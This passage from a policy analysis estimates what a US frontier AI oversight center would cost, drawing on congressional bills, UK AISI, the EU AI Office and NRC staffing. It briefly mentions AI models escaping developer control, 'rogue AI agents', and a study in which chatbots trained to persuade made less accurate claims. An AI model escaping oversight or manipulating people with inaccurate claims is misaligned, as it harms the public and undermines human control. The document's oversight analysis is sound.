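Several of these advocates would build the center in stages, which makes practical sense because nobody yet knows how much work it will have and hiring takes time. FedScoop reported that when Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised CAISI's funding to $100 million, he said its exact needs were not yet knowable. Growing from 25 people to 160 in 18 months would mean hiring seven or eight a month, even if nobody left, in a field where private employers pay more than twice as much.

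New agencies can also fail by taking on too much at once. Khan sees this risk in OpenAI's plan, which would have the same few experts at CAISI build several new and scientifically immature functions at once. OpenAI recommends adding duties gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. The Federation of American Scientists would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, review the center after three years and adjust its size.

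Starting small works better for staff than for buildings. A center can add reviewers as its workload grows, but a secure facility takes so long to build that the government would have to begin planning and buying before it knew how many models it would need to test. Building a small cluster with room to expand would limit the waste if the government's estimate was wrong.

Khan warns that Congress could cancel state rules years before CAISI could replace them. California's frontier AI law is already in force and has its own penalties. If Congress canceled it while CAISI still had 20 to 30 employees, starting small would leave the country with less oversight than it has now. Congress could avoid that by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had shown it could complete its reviews on time.

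## The sums in congressional bills and budget requests

Members of Congress have also proposed funding for this work, from $10 million in a 2024 bill to $100 million a year in a 2026 draft. They have not published staffing plans like the Institute for Progress's, so the best way to judge a figure is to compare it with the duties in the same bill. All the sums are authorizations, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

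| Bill | Date | Sum authorized | Experts hired outside normal pay rules | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9497 | September 2024 | $10 million | Existing authority extended to 2029 | No |
| S. 5616 | December 2024 | $50 million, with no year stated | Up to 50 | Yes |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | No limit | No |
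| H.R. 9363 | June 2026 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Up to 15 | No |

### Two bills from 2024

H.R. 9497 would have created a center at NIST to study and test the safety and reliability of AI systems, which the US AI Safety Institute was already doing. LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), which summarizes a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report, puts the sum at $10 million for the center and a group of outside organizations supporting it. The institute was already receiving that much each year. The bill's main effect would have been to give the center a basis in law, which would have lapsed after six years unless Congress extended it, according to Modern Action's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*.

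The center's standards would have been voluntary, and companies would not have had to share private data. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The committee passed it in September 2024, but it never became law.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December, was far more ambitious. It would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office could have prohibited the release of a model if its developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to ten years in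 prison.

The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office without naming a year, so this was probably a one-time sum and not a yearly budget. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the civil-service rules on hiring, pay and dismissal, and any number under them. Eight agencies, including the Energy Department and the NSA, would each have lent the office at least one person for a year or more.

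At the Institute for Progress's average of $456,000 per employee, 50 people would cost about $23 million a year, and $50 million would last a little over two years. The money would run out sooner if the office used its freedom on pay to match salaries at AI companies. Fifty salaries of $500,000, roughly what software engineers at those companies earn, would cost $25 million a year before benefits, computing or rent.

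The deadlines were also tight. The bill gave the department 180 days to open the office and required five sets of rules, standards and procedures within a year of becoming law, so the office might have had only six months to write them. These included the test that every developer would run before a release, and rules on how companies selling advanced chips or cloud computing should check their foreign customers.

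Romney's bill kept the cost of an ordinary review down by having developers test their own models. A developer would run the office's test and send in the results, and the office would then decide whether to open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days. The office would need few testers and perhaps no secure computing facility. It could demand more material, but it would still depend heavily on the developer's account.

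Blocking a model would have been more expensive. The developer could ask for a second review, which the office had to prioritize and complete within 90 days. The developer could then appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who had another 90 days. One disputed model could have occupied officials for nine months. Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, so no committee had time to examine whether $50 million was enough.

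### The $100 million draft

The largest sum is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. It would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, and CAISI could carry unspent money forward.

The draft gives CAISI 27 duties. Some are central to oversight, such as evaluating models and licensing private auditors. But CAISI would also develop tools for detecting AI-generated content, list the occupations most in need of AI training, and study how the government could use AI against fraud. As with the Institute for Progress's equipped center, much of the money would go to work that has little to do with checking frontier developers.

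CAISI could hire any number of technical experts outside the normal pay scale and pay them up to the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. Paying 100 experts that much, instead of the normal maximum of $195,200, would add roughly $10 million a year. Most of them could still earn much more at an AI company.

The draft would also let CAISI charge large developers and the auditors it licenses enough to cover its costs, and spend the fees without waiting for Congress to appropriate them. If seven developers split the full $100 million equally, each would pay about $14 million a year. That would be a very small share of revenue for the biggest companies, but almost 3% for a developer just above the draft's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue.

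Fees would probably bring in little at first. CAISI would have to set them by formal rulemaking, with public notice and comment, which often takes a year or more. Under the draft, the center's legal basis would expire three years after enactment.

### How the private audits would work

An organization applying for a license as a private auditor, or independent verification organization (IVO), would send CAISI a plan describing its tests and methods. CAISI's director could grant the license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate for each kind of catastrophic risk.

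The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that a model causes by helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

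Each large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and be audited every six months after that. The auditor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to CAISI on whether the developer was following its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. Within 30 days, the developer would have to tell CAISI how it was responding, and the auditor would give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. CAISI could order extra audits and refer cases to the Attorney General, but the developer could still reject the auditor's recommendations.

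The developers would hire the auditors, but CAISI would still need experts of its own, because judging whether an auditor's biological weapons tests are adequate takes someone who could have designed them. Auditing seven developers twice a year would produce 14 reports. If four people spent a month on each, reviewing them would take about five full-time staff. Licensing auditors, writing rules and reviewing incident reports might take another 15, and an office of 20 would cost about $9 million a year.

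On these assumptions, the audit scheme would use less than a tenth of the $100 million. There would be little time to see whether it works, because the audits would start a year after enactment and the center that licenses the auditors would expire two years after that. Whether enough qualified auditors exist is a separate problem.

Some enforcement costs would fall on the states. Their attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports and could sue over violations of the draft's disclosure rules. Penalties could reach $1 million per day of violation. State enforcement could help a small federal office, but only if states had lawyers and technical advisers available.

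### Why the same sponsor also proposed $20 million

Obernolte also introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, two weeks after releasing the draft. The version that went before the House Science Committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. At $456,000 per employee, that would pay for about 44 people, compared with the 20 to 30 at CAISI now.

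This bill gives the center a shorter list of duties. It would test American and foreign systems, help improve their security, support voluntary standards and track foreign progress. It would have no power to make or enforce rules. Better tests would help officials understand a model, but no government could use the information that a developer gave the center to regulate that developer. The director could also choose not to publish the results.

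At most 15 experts could receive special pay. The center's legal basis would end after five years, although the money runs for six. If the bill became law in December 2026, the center would close less than three months into fiscal 2032. The bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center needs more money or power or should be housed elsewhere.

The smaller figure results from a House rule that, according to Transformer, prevents a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The ceiling here was $20 million. The rule applies to introduced bills, and Obernolte and Trahan had released the text with the larger figure only as a discussion draft, so they could propose any sum.

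Accounts differ on what happened when Obernolte tried to raise the figure. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that the rule stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call reported from the committee's June 25 session that he offered an amendment for $100 million a year, called the existing level "insufficient" and then withdrew the amendment. FedScoop gave the same account. Roll Call's account is better evidence because it quotes public remarks by him and others.

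The ceiling may still explain why Obernolte withdrew the $100 million proposal. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said that he supported a higher level but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on special hires, and admitted that he did not know the right number for that either. The committee approved the bill unanimously without voting on the $100 million.

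Obernolte's figure looks more like a rough estimate than a calculation. In early June he proposed $100 million for a center that would license auditors and review incident reports. Three weeks later he proposed the same amount for a center that would do neither. If he had added up the cost of each task, the total would have fallen when he dropped those two. He may well be right that CAISI needs several times its present budget, but his figure is weak evidence that it needs $100 million rather than $60 million or $150 million.

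### New duties without a clear budget

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. Akul Saxena explained in Broadband Breakfast that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The split separated much of the oversight work from the funding. H.R. 9363 authorizes $20 million only for the center, while the auditing scheme went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

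The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put its oversight scheme under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, rules for licensing auditors, and criteria for when a change to a model is substantial. The section that sets these deadlines provides no money to meet them.

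If the bill became law in December 2026, the rules would be due in June 2027, before fiscal year 2028 began. The under secretary would therefore have to hire staff with fiscal 2027 money, and Congress has not yet decided how much of that there will be. Without its own appropriation, the new office would have to borrow people and funds from elsewhere in the Commerce Department, perhaps including CAISI.

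Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need a licensed auditor. Companies above lower thresholds, of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending, would need only a yearly audit of whether they were following their own safety plans. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not use them to bring in more companies.

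According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an emergency order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million. To move from advice to enforcement, the government would need staff who could investigate such a danger within days and lawyers who could defend the order in court. The Government Accountability Office would also monitor whether there were enough private auditors.

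The American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's bill of November 2026, would rely on the NSA for 30-day reviews. MeriTalk describes the reviews in some detail but mentions no funding for them. Even if Congress funded them, the public might not learn how much they cost, because the NSA's budget is secret. The bill has gone to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees.

The cost would depend heavily on what counts as a "substantial" modification, because developers would have to submit a model before its initial release and again after a substantial modification. In the earlier example, five developers each releasing four models a year required about 22 full-time reviewers. If each model also had two substantial modifications, the number of reviews would triple from 20 to 60, and the agency would need about 65 reviewers at a cost of nearly $30 million a year. A narrower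 definition of "substantial" could save more money than almost any change to staff pay.

The definition of a frontier model can also affect the cost. The Great American AI Act and Romney's bill both use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, which officials can check from a developer's records. A bill that Senator Mark Warner prepared for the U.S. Senate (2026) would create an AI Risk Board and provide for testing before public release. It covers models that perform well at tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition tracks danger more closely than a computing threshold, since a dangerous model isn't necessarily large, but officials might have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

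### How the Congressional Budget Office prices a duty

When a bill gives no sum for a new duty, CBO estimates how many employees the work will take, based on similar requirements elsewhere, and multiplies that number by an average cost per employee.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimates the cost of a bill that would have required NIST to adapt its database of security flaws to AI, support related standards and design a voluntary process for reporting AI incidents. CBO expected this work to take three employees at $250,000 each, or $750,000 a year. It put the total at $3 million over fiscal 2025 to 2029. Five full years would come to $3.75 million before inflation, but CBO expected spending of less than $500,000 in the first year, probably because hiring takes time.

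The Congressional Budget Office estimated similarly small costs for other AI bills from 2024: $1 million over five years in *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), and $6 million in *H.R. 7532, Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024), which covers federal agencies' own AI. None of these bills would have created an organization that tests frontier models. Three people can design an incident reporting form but could not investigate many of the incidents that companies reported on it.

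CBO's cost per person is also well below the Institute for Progress's $351,360. At CBO's rate, the 184 people in the institute's equipped center would cost $46 million instead of about $65 million. But CBO's figure is for NIST employees in general, and the experts who test frontier models cost more to recruit. H.R. 9363's $20 million would pay for 80 people at CBO's rate but leave nothing for computing or contracts, so the earlier figure of 44 is more realistic.

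CBO made no spending estimate for the more demanding bills. For H.R. 9497, it did not work out how or when NIST would spend the $10 million. It also made no spending estimate for S. 3312, a Senate bill that would have required organizations running high-risk AI systems to certify that they met new testing standards. Because nobody had written those standards yet, CBO could not tell whether the cost to companies would exceed $200 million, the threshold above which federal law treats a private-sector requirement as expensive (Congressional Budget Office, 2024). The Great American AI Act would present the same difficulty, since CAISI would set the minimum audit requirements only after the bill passed.

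### The president's requests and the end of the session

Presidents have requested more than Congress has provided. The Biden administration reportedly requested $82.7 million for fiscal 2025, although that figure is unconfirmed and may include other AI work at NIST. The institute at NIST received $10 million that year. If the reported figure is right and covers only that institute, the request almost exactly matched the Institute for Progress's later estimate for an equipped center.

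The Trump administration's $27 million request for fiscal 2027 is $7 million more than H.R. 9363 would authorize, so the bill's ceiling would not cover even the administration's plan. Congress can and often does appropriate more than it has authorized, but opponents of a larger budget can easily cite a low authorization against it.

CAISI will get neither sum unless Congress finishes its 2027 spending bills. If Congress passes another stopgap law in December instead, CAISI's funding will probably stay at $10 million. CAISI cannot safely offer permanent jobs to 34 new people when it expects $27 million but may receive $10 million.

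Other security agencies are finding it easier to get money. According to MeriTalk, Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in fiscal 2027, about $77 million more than in 2026. That increase is more than seven times CAISI's appropriation. The proposal includes at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing to help civilian agencies protect their own systems. None of the money would pay for checking frontier developers, but the proposal suggests that Congress will spend on AI security when an established agency does the work.

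By mid-September, no bill in the Obernolte–Trahan package had reached the House floor. Obernolte told a broadband industry conference that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and that the package's bills could be combined for a December vote, Saxena reported. A day earlier, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

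The bill that House Republicans hoped in late November to pass would authorize $100 million a year for three years, the same as the June draft. House leaders would presumably have to lift the $20 million ceiling to allow it, and the Senate would have to agree. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends on January 3 lapses and would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress, and the science panel's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment, according to FedScoop.

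## What the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office spend

Britain and the European Union already fund larger bodies than CAISI, whose funding Congress is still debating. UK AISI is an advisory body, like CAISI. The EU AI Office has fewer technical staff than UK AISI, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and fine its developer.

### UK AISI's yearly budget

The AI Security Institute's website puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. That figure is slightly out of date, because the research budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million for the year that ended in March 2026 and £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the next four years. The department described the lower sum as enough to "maintain current operations", although it is a cut of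 9% before inflation, and warned that it might move money between years and programs. A different department may now control the budget. By September 2026 the AI minister belonged to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

Two other sums, £66 million a year and £240 million, often appear beside the yearly figure, and Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* mentions both. The £240 million is four years of funding at £60 million a year, so adding it to the yearly figure would count the same money twice.

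In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million in start-up money for the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The money was not purely for safety, because the taskforce was at first also supposed to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models. People sometimes quote the £100 million as a yearly budget, but the government later promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as a yearly amount for the rest of the decade, which suggests that the original sum covered at least two financial years. Split evenly over two years, it would come to £50 million a year, less than the institute receives now.

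The budget is about to rise. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards. The announcement gave no period for this money, but three years is a plausible guess because it spreads new funding for another research body, the AI Economics Institute, over three years. UK AISI would then have about £100 million a year, or about £90 million if the money lasts four years.

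### Costs that other budgets cover

UK AISI also awards grants to outside researchers. These total more than £15 million, but it is unclear from its website whether they come out of the £66 million. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes one program that offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. If the institute paid £15 million in grants from a single year's budget, it would have £51 million left for its own work. Research grants usually run for several years, though, so the yearly effect is probably much smaller.

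Computing is a bigger omission. The institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of national computing, which the government funds separately. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, lists up to £250 million for cloud capacity and £750 million for the next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh. Universities and companies use these machines too, so adding the full £1.5 billion to UK AISI's budget would greatly overstate its resources. If the institute used 2% of that capacity over a five-year life, its share would be worth £6 million a year, or about $8 million. The Institute for Progress budgeted $5.7 million a year for computing in its equipped CAISI.

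The British government also created a team to recruit AI experts, modeled on top commercial search firms and staffed by recruiters from companies such as X and Google DeepMind. DSIT credits this team with building UK AISI up to more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An American center that had to do its own recruiting would need more support staff or fill its posts more slowly.

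Britain also pays other bodies for work that some US proposals would give to CAISI. The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory can probably accept such help more safely than a body that tests those companies' models.

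### What the money produces

By January 2026, UK AISI had tested 30 frontier models, or about 14 a year since its launch in November 2023. This average does not measure how long a single test takes, because several models may have been in testing at once, some for days and others for months. A body with a 30-day deadline would need to know the length of each test.

Dividing the £66 million budget by 14 models gives almost £5 million per model. Testing a model must cost much less than that, because the institute does a lot of other work. It studies how to keep AI systems under human control, how well companies' safeguards resist misuse, and how AI might influence people's views. It develops Inspect, free testing software that other evaluators use. Its staff also produced ten peer-reviewed papers for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

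Staffing estimates depend heavily on whether they include this other work. UK AISI has roughly seven technical employees for each model it tests in a year. A US body with the same ratio that tested 20 models would need more than 140 technical staff, compared with the 22 reviewers in the earlier example. Neither number is a good forecast, because the lower one leaves out the people who design new tests and the higher one assumes that research must grow with the number of models tested.

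UK AISI's research can involve large experiments. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, its researchers and several universities tested how well chatbots could change people's political opinions, using 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. They found that training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Making models larger or tailoring arguments to each person mattered less. The more persuasive models also tended to make less accurate claims.

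Officials can learn from a study like this which dangers to test for. It would rarely fit inside a 30-day review, because the researchers have to recruit participants, run the conversations and check a huge number of factual claims. An oversight body therefore needs some staff who never work on release reviews. Anyone who judges its budget only by the number of models it tests will undervalue their work.

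Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's routine testing had found a large number of vulnerabilities in models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers list some of these in their safety documents. However, a count of vulnerabilities does not show how dangerous they were or how many the testers missed.

UK AISI's influence also comes partly from its people. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer reported that the institute contributes to regulation elsewhere in government and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These links cost almost nothing, and a larger appropriation would not give CAISI similar ones.

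None of this gives UK AISI the power to compel access to a model or stop its release. According to Westminster Brief, Anneliese Dodds, an MP from the governing Labour Party, told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's analysis before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law.

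Dodds's example doesn't prove that UK AISI's tests were poor, because testers who concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons may not examine how a company will let the public edit photographs. Even if UK AISI had predicted the problem, it could only have advised xAI.

### Six, eight or ten times CAISI's funding

The ratio of British to American funding depends on the budget year used for each body. Transformer's "almost six times" matches £66 million divided by the $15 million CAISI has this year, including its temporary loan. The Associated Press's eight to one matches this year's planned £60 million divided by CAISI's $10 million appropriation.

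| UK AISI's yearly budget | In dollars | Compared with CAISI's $10 million | Compared with CAISI's $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 million (planned for 2026–27) | $80 million | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |
| £66 million (2025–26) | $88 million | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £90 million (if the extra £120 million lasts four years) | $120 million | 12 times | 8.0 times |
| £100 million (if it lasts three years) | $133 million | 13.3 times | 8.9 times |

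A ratio of ten could come from rounding up 8.8 or from comparing totals that cover different periods. Mahmood, for example, gives totals of more than $330 million for Britain and $30 million for CAISI, a ratio of 11. The British total appears to be the £240 million for the four years to March 2030, converted at a slightly higher exchange rate, while CAISI's total covers three past years. Per year, the ratio is about eight.

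The British institute has eight times as much as its American counterpart this year on the fairest comparison of regular funding, though a ratio of five or six better reflects what each body can spend. If Congress granted the president's request of $27 million, the British institute would still have about three times as much, before counting the new £120 million.

UK AISI has more than three times as many employees as CAISI and more than five times the money. Spending on grants, contracts and computing could explain part of the difference between these ratios, and CAISI may also rely on other NIST staff whom its own budget does not pay for. Multiplying CAISI's budget by six would therefore not necessarily give it six times as many experts.

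### The EU AI Office's staff and likely cost

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It carries out the Commission's duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and also promotes AI research and innovation. Because it does both, its total headcount is a poor measure of its capacity for oversight.

The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave those figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules after the revelations about Mythos. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) reports that the safety unit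 and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in August. So about half the office works on enforcement, with perhaps 30 people in the regulation and compliance unit.

Hiring has been slow. The Commission intended the office to have more than 140 employees when it opened in June 2024 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). About a year later it had more than 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year (Transformer, *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). That would have brought it to at least 160, but Virkkunen's figure in 2026 was only a little above 140. In November 2025 the office also wanted 53 more people to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision (MLex, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

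The European Commission expects to offer about 40 contract jobs in enforcement during 2027, according to its latest recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). If the Commission filled them all and nobody left, the two units would grow from 71 people to 111. But the jobs depend on an EU budget that lawmakers have not agreed, and the Commission may postpone or cancel the hiring.

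The EU AI Office's employment terms help explain why expert staff are hard to find. Contracts last one year and can be extended to a maximum of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a general selection test. The Commission wants people who can test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or resist human control, and AI companies can offer those people permanent jobs, higher pay and a much faster hiring decision.

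The office's costs are part of the Commission's wider accounts, so we can only estimate its spending from its staff. The financial statement for another Commission proposal, published by EU Monitor, put the average yearly cost at €152,000 for a temporary agent (a better-paid type of employee on a longer contract) and €82,000 for a contract agent. At those rates, staff would cost between €11 million and €21 million a year for the whole office, and between €6 million and €11 million for the two enforcement units. Adding 40 contract agents would cost about €3.3 million a year. These are rough limits, because the rates come from a different program and may be several years old. They also exclude computing and any testing the Commission buys from outside firms, which could be expensive.

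### What enforcement adds to the work

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models, an AI Act category that includes frontier models, took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now require information from developers, evaluate their models, order corrective action and impose fines. Most breaches can cost a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

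Some of the new jobs resemble those at UK AISI. Technology specialists will develop and run evaluations and follow new risks. But they will also work with lawyers to investigate possible violations, sometimes together with national authorities. The notice advertises jobs for lawyers with experience of investigations in fields such as competition law or product safety, paralegals to organize evidence and keep case files, and operations staff to track each developer's deadlines and spot inconsistencies in its answers.

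UK AISI does not need most of these people because it has no case to open when a developer ignores its recommendations. To act against a developer that ignores it, the Commission has to prove what happened, give the company a chance to respond and prepare for an appeal. If each investigation took six people a full year, five at once would occupy 30 of the 71 staff in the two units, leaving 41 to run evaluations, write guidance and watch every other developer.

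The companies could also afford to contest a fine. A developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million, more than 50 times the highest estimate of the two units' staff costs, so it could reasonably spend more on a single case than the Commission spends on all its AI enforcement staff. The possible fine gives the office leverage that UK AISI lacks, but it also raises the standard of evidence the office must meet.

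The EU AI Office's workload keeps growing. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that took effect in July 2026, gave the office more investigative powers and extended its authority to AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office also supervises AI systems whose supplier built the underlying model. It has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, from whistleblowers at AI companies and from businesses that depend on others' models. Staff have to read every complaint, even minor ones, and decide whether to investigate.

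The office gets advice from a panel of 60 independent scientists and technical help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, while national authorities supervise many other uses of AI. The AI Act also does not require the Commission to approve each model before release, so the office can choose which models to examine and put off less urgent cases. A US body with a compulsory 30-day review could not do this. The office's 71 enforcement staff are therefore not evidence that 71 people could handle such reviews.

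The office may have too few staff even for its current work. The Commission is advertising for 40 more people as its powers begin, and Politis reported concerns among policymakers and AI experts about whether the office has enough staff. An earlier opinion piece in European Business Review argued that the 80 extra staff promised in 2023 were too few and would also have to work on international coordination and other tasks. Nobody has tested the stronger claim that the office cannot enforce the law, because the powers are only a few months old.

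### Cost per employee and the lessons for a US body

UK AISI's cost per employee is uncertain because its website gives the number of technical staff but not the total, which also includes policy, operations and strategy teams. Dividing £60 million by 100 technical staff gives £600,000 each (about $800,000), which is certainly too high. With 150 employees in total, the figure would be £400,000 (about $530,000), and with 200 it would be £300,000 (about $400,000). The Institute for Progress's average of $456,000 for an American center falls between the last two figures.

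The EU estimate of €82,000 to €152,000 per person, or about $94,000 to $175,000 at an assumed $1.15 to the euro, covers only employment. The closest American comparison is the Institute for Progress's $351,360, which also leaves out contracts and computing. European staff therefore appear to cost half as much or less, partly because public pay is lower in Brussels. The office's hiring record suggests that this lower pay has left jobs unfilled.

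| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £60 million planned for 2026–27, before any of the extra £120 million | Roughly €11 million to €21 million for staff alone |
| Staff | More than 100 technical, plus other teams | More than 140, of whom 71 are in the two enforcement units |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Compulsory since August 2026 |
| Power to penalize developers | None | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of revenue for most breaches |

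The British figures are the best available guide to what serious independent testing costs. They suggest that about $80 million a year, plus access to national computing resources, can support more than 100 technical staff who examine about 14 models a year and do substantial research. Obernolte's $100 million and the Institute for Progress's $84 million are therefore realistic for a center doing similar work, while $20 million would pay for a much smaller one. AI experts generally earn more in the United States, so the same team would probably cost more there.

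The European figures are more useful for estimating how much legal powers would add to the cost. A US center could combine UK AISI's testing with an enforcement staff the size of the EU's regulation and compliance unit. Those 30 extra people, at the Institute for Progress's average cost per person, would add about $14 million a year and bring the annual total to roughly $94 million. If the center also hired the 40 enforcement staff that the Commission wants, the total would be about $112 million. Litigation in American courts could raise legal costs further, and a compulsory review of every model before release would require more testers, since neither the British nor the European body has to finish testing by a model's release date.

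## Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffing as a benchmark

Companies need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build or run a commercial power reactor in the United States, and NRC inspectors check the reactor for as long as it operates. Neither the British nor the European AI body has this kind of licensing power. For fiscal 2026 the NRC had $971.5 million, almost 100 times CAISI's appropriation, and 2,802 full-time-equivalent staff. It oversees 95 power reactors, along with research reactors, fuel factories, nuclear waste, and radioactive materials in hospitals and industry.

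### The budget and the recent cuts

About three-quarters of the NRC's budget goes to reactor safety. The figures below come from the agency's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, and each program's figure includes its share of the costs of offices, computing and management.

| Program | Fiscal 2025 budget | Fiscal 2026 budget | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $600 million, 1,887 FTEs | $609 million, 1,747 FTEs | $555 million, 1,622 FTEs |
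| New reactors | $123 million, 370 FTEs | $136 million, 402 FTEs | $131 million, 389 FTEs |
| Nuclear materials and waste | $205 million, 601 FTEs | $208 million, 585 FTEs | $192 million, 533 FTEs |
| Inspector General | $16 million, 63 FTEs | $19 million, 68 FTEs | $14 million, 63 FTEs |
| Total | $944 million, 2,921 FTEs | $971 million, 2,802 FTEs | $892 million, 2,606 FTEs |

The NRC's 2027 budget request would provide for 11% fewer staff than its 2025 budget. Much of the reduction stems from two policy changes. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the agency to license and inspect more efficiently, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to rewrite its regulations and decide on applications within fixed periods of 12 or 18 months. The cuts are mainly in the operating reactor program, where licensing staff would drop from 380 in the 2025 budget to 303 in the 2027 request, and oversight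 staff from 510 to 445. Licensing staff for new reactors would rise from 127 to 161.

The NRC has also been losing staff. It gained 68 employees in fiscal 2024, but lost a net 230 in 2025 and expected to lose another 160 in 2026. It attributes the 2025 increase in departures mainly to the government's deferred resignation program, which let employees agree to leave at a later date. But by its own count, only 23 people left under that program in 2025 and 90 more in 2026. Competition from private employers probably matters more over time. The NRC recruits well at entry level but struggles to keep engineers as they approach their peak market value.

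The ADVANCE Act also gave the NRC new powers to hire and pay specialists. The agency has not used the hiring powers, because it expected a reorganization to reduce its needs. Several of the CAISI bills would grant similar powers, which would achieve just as little under leaders trying to shrink the center.

At a Senate hearing in May 2026, some senators asked whether a smaller NRC could maintain its standards (Nuclear News, *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing*, 2026). One senator welcomed the savings from a recent revision of the inspection program but urged the agency to move deliberately (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, hearing transcript, 2026). It will not be clear soon whether it can, because severe reactor accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little.

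### How the work creates jobs

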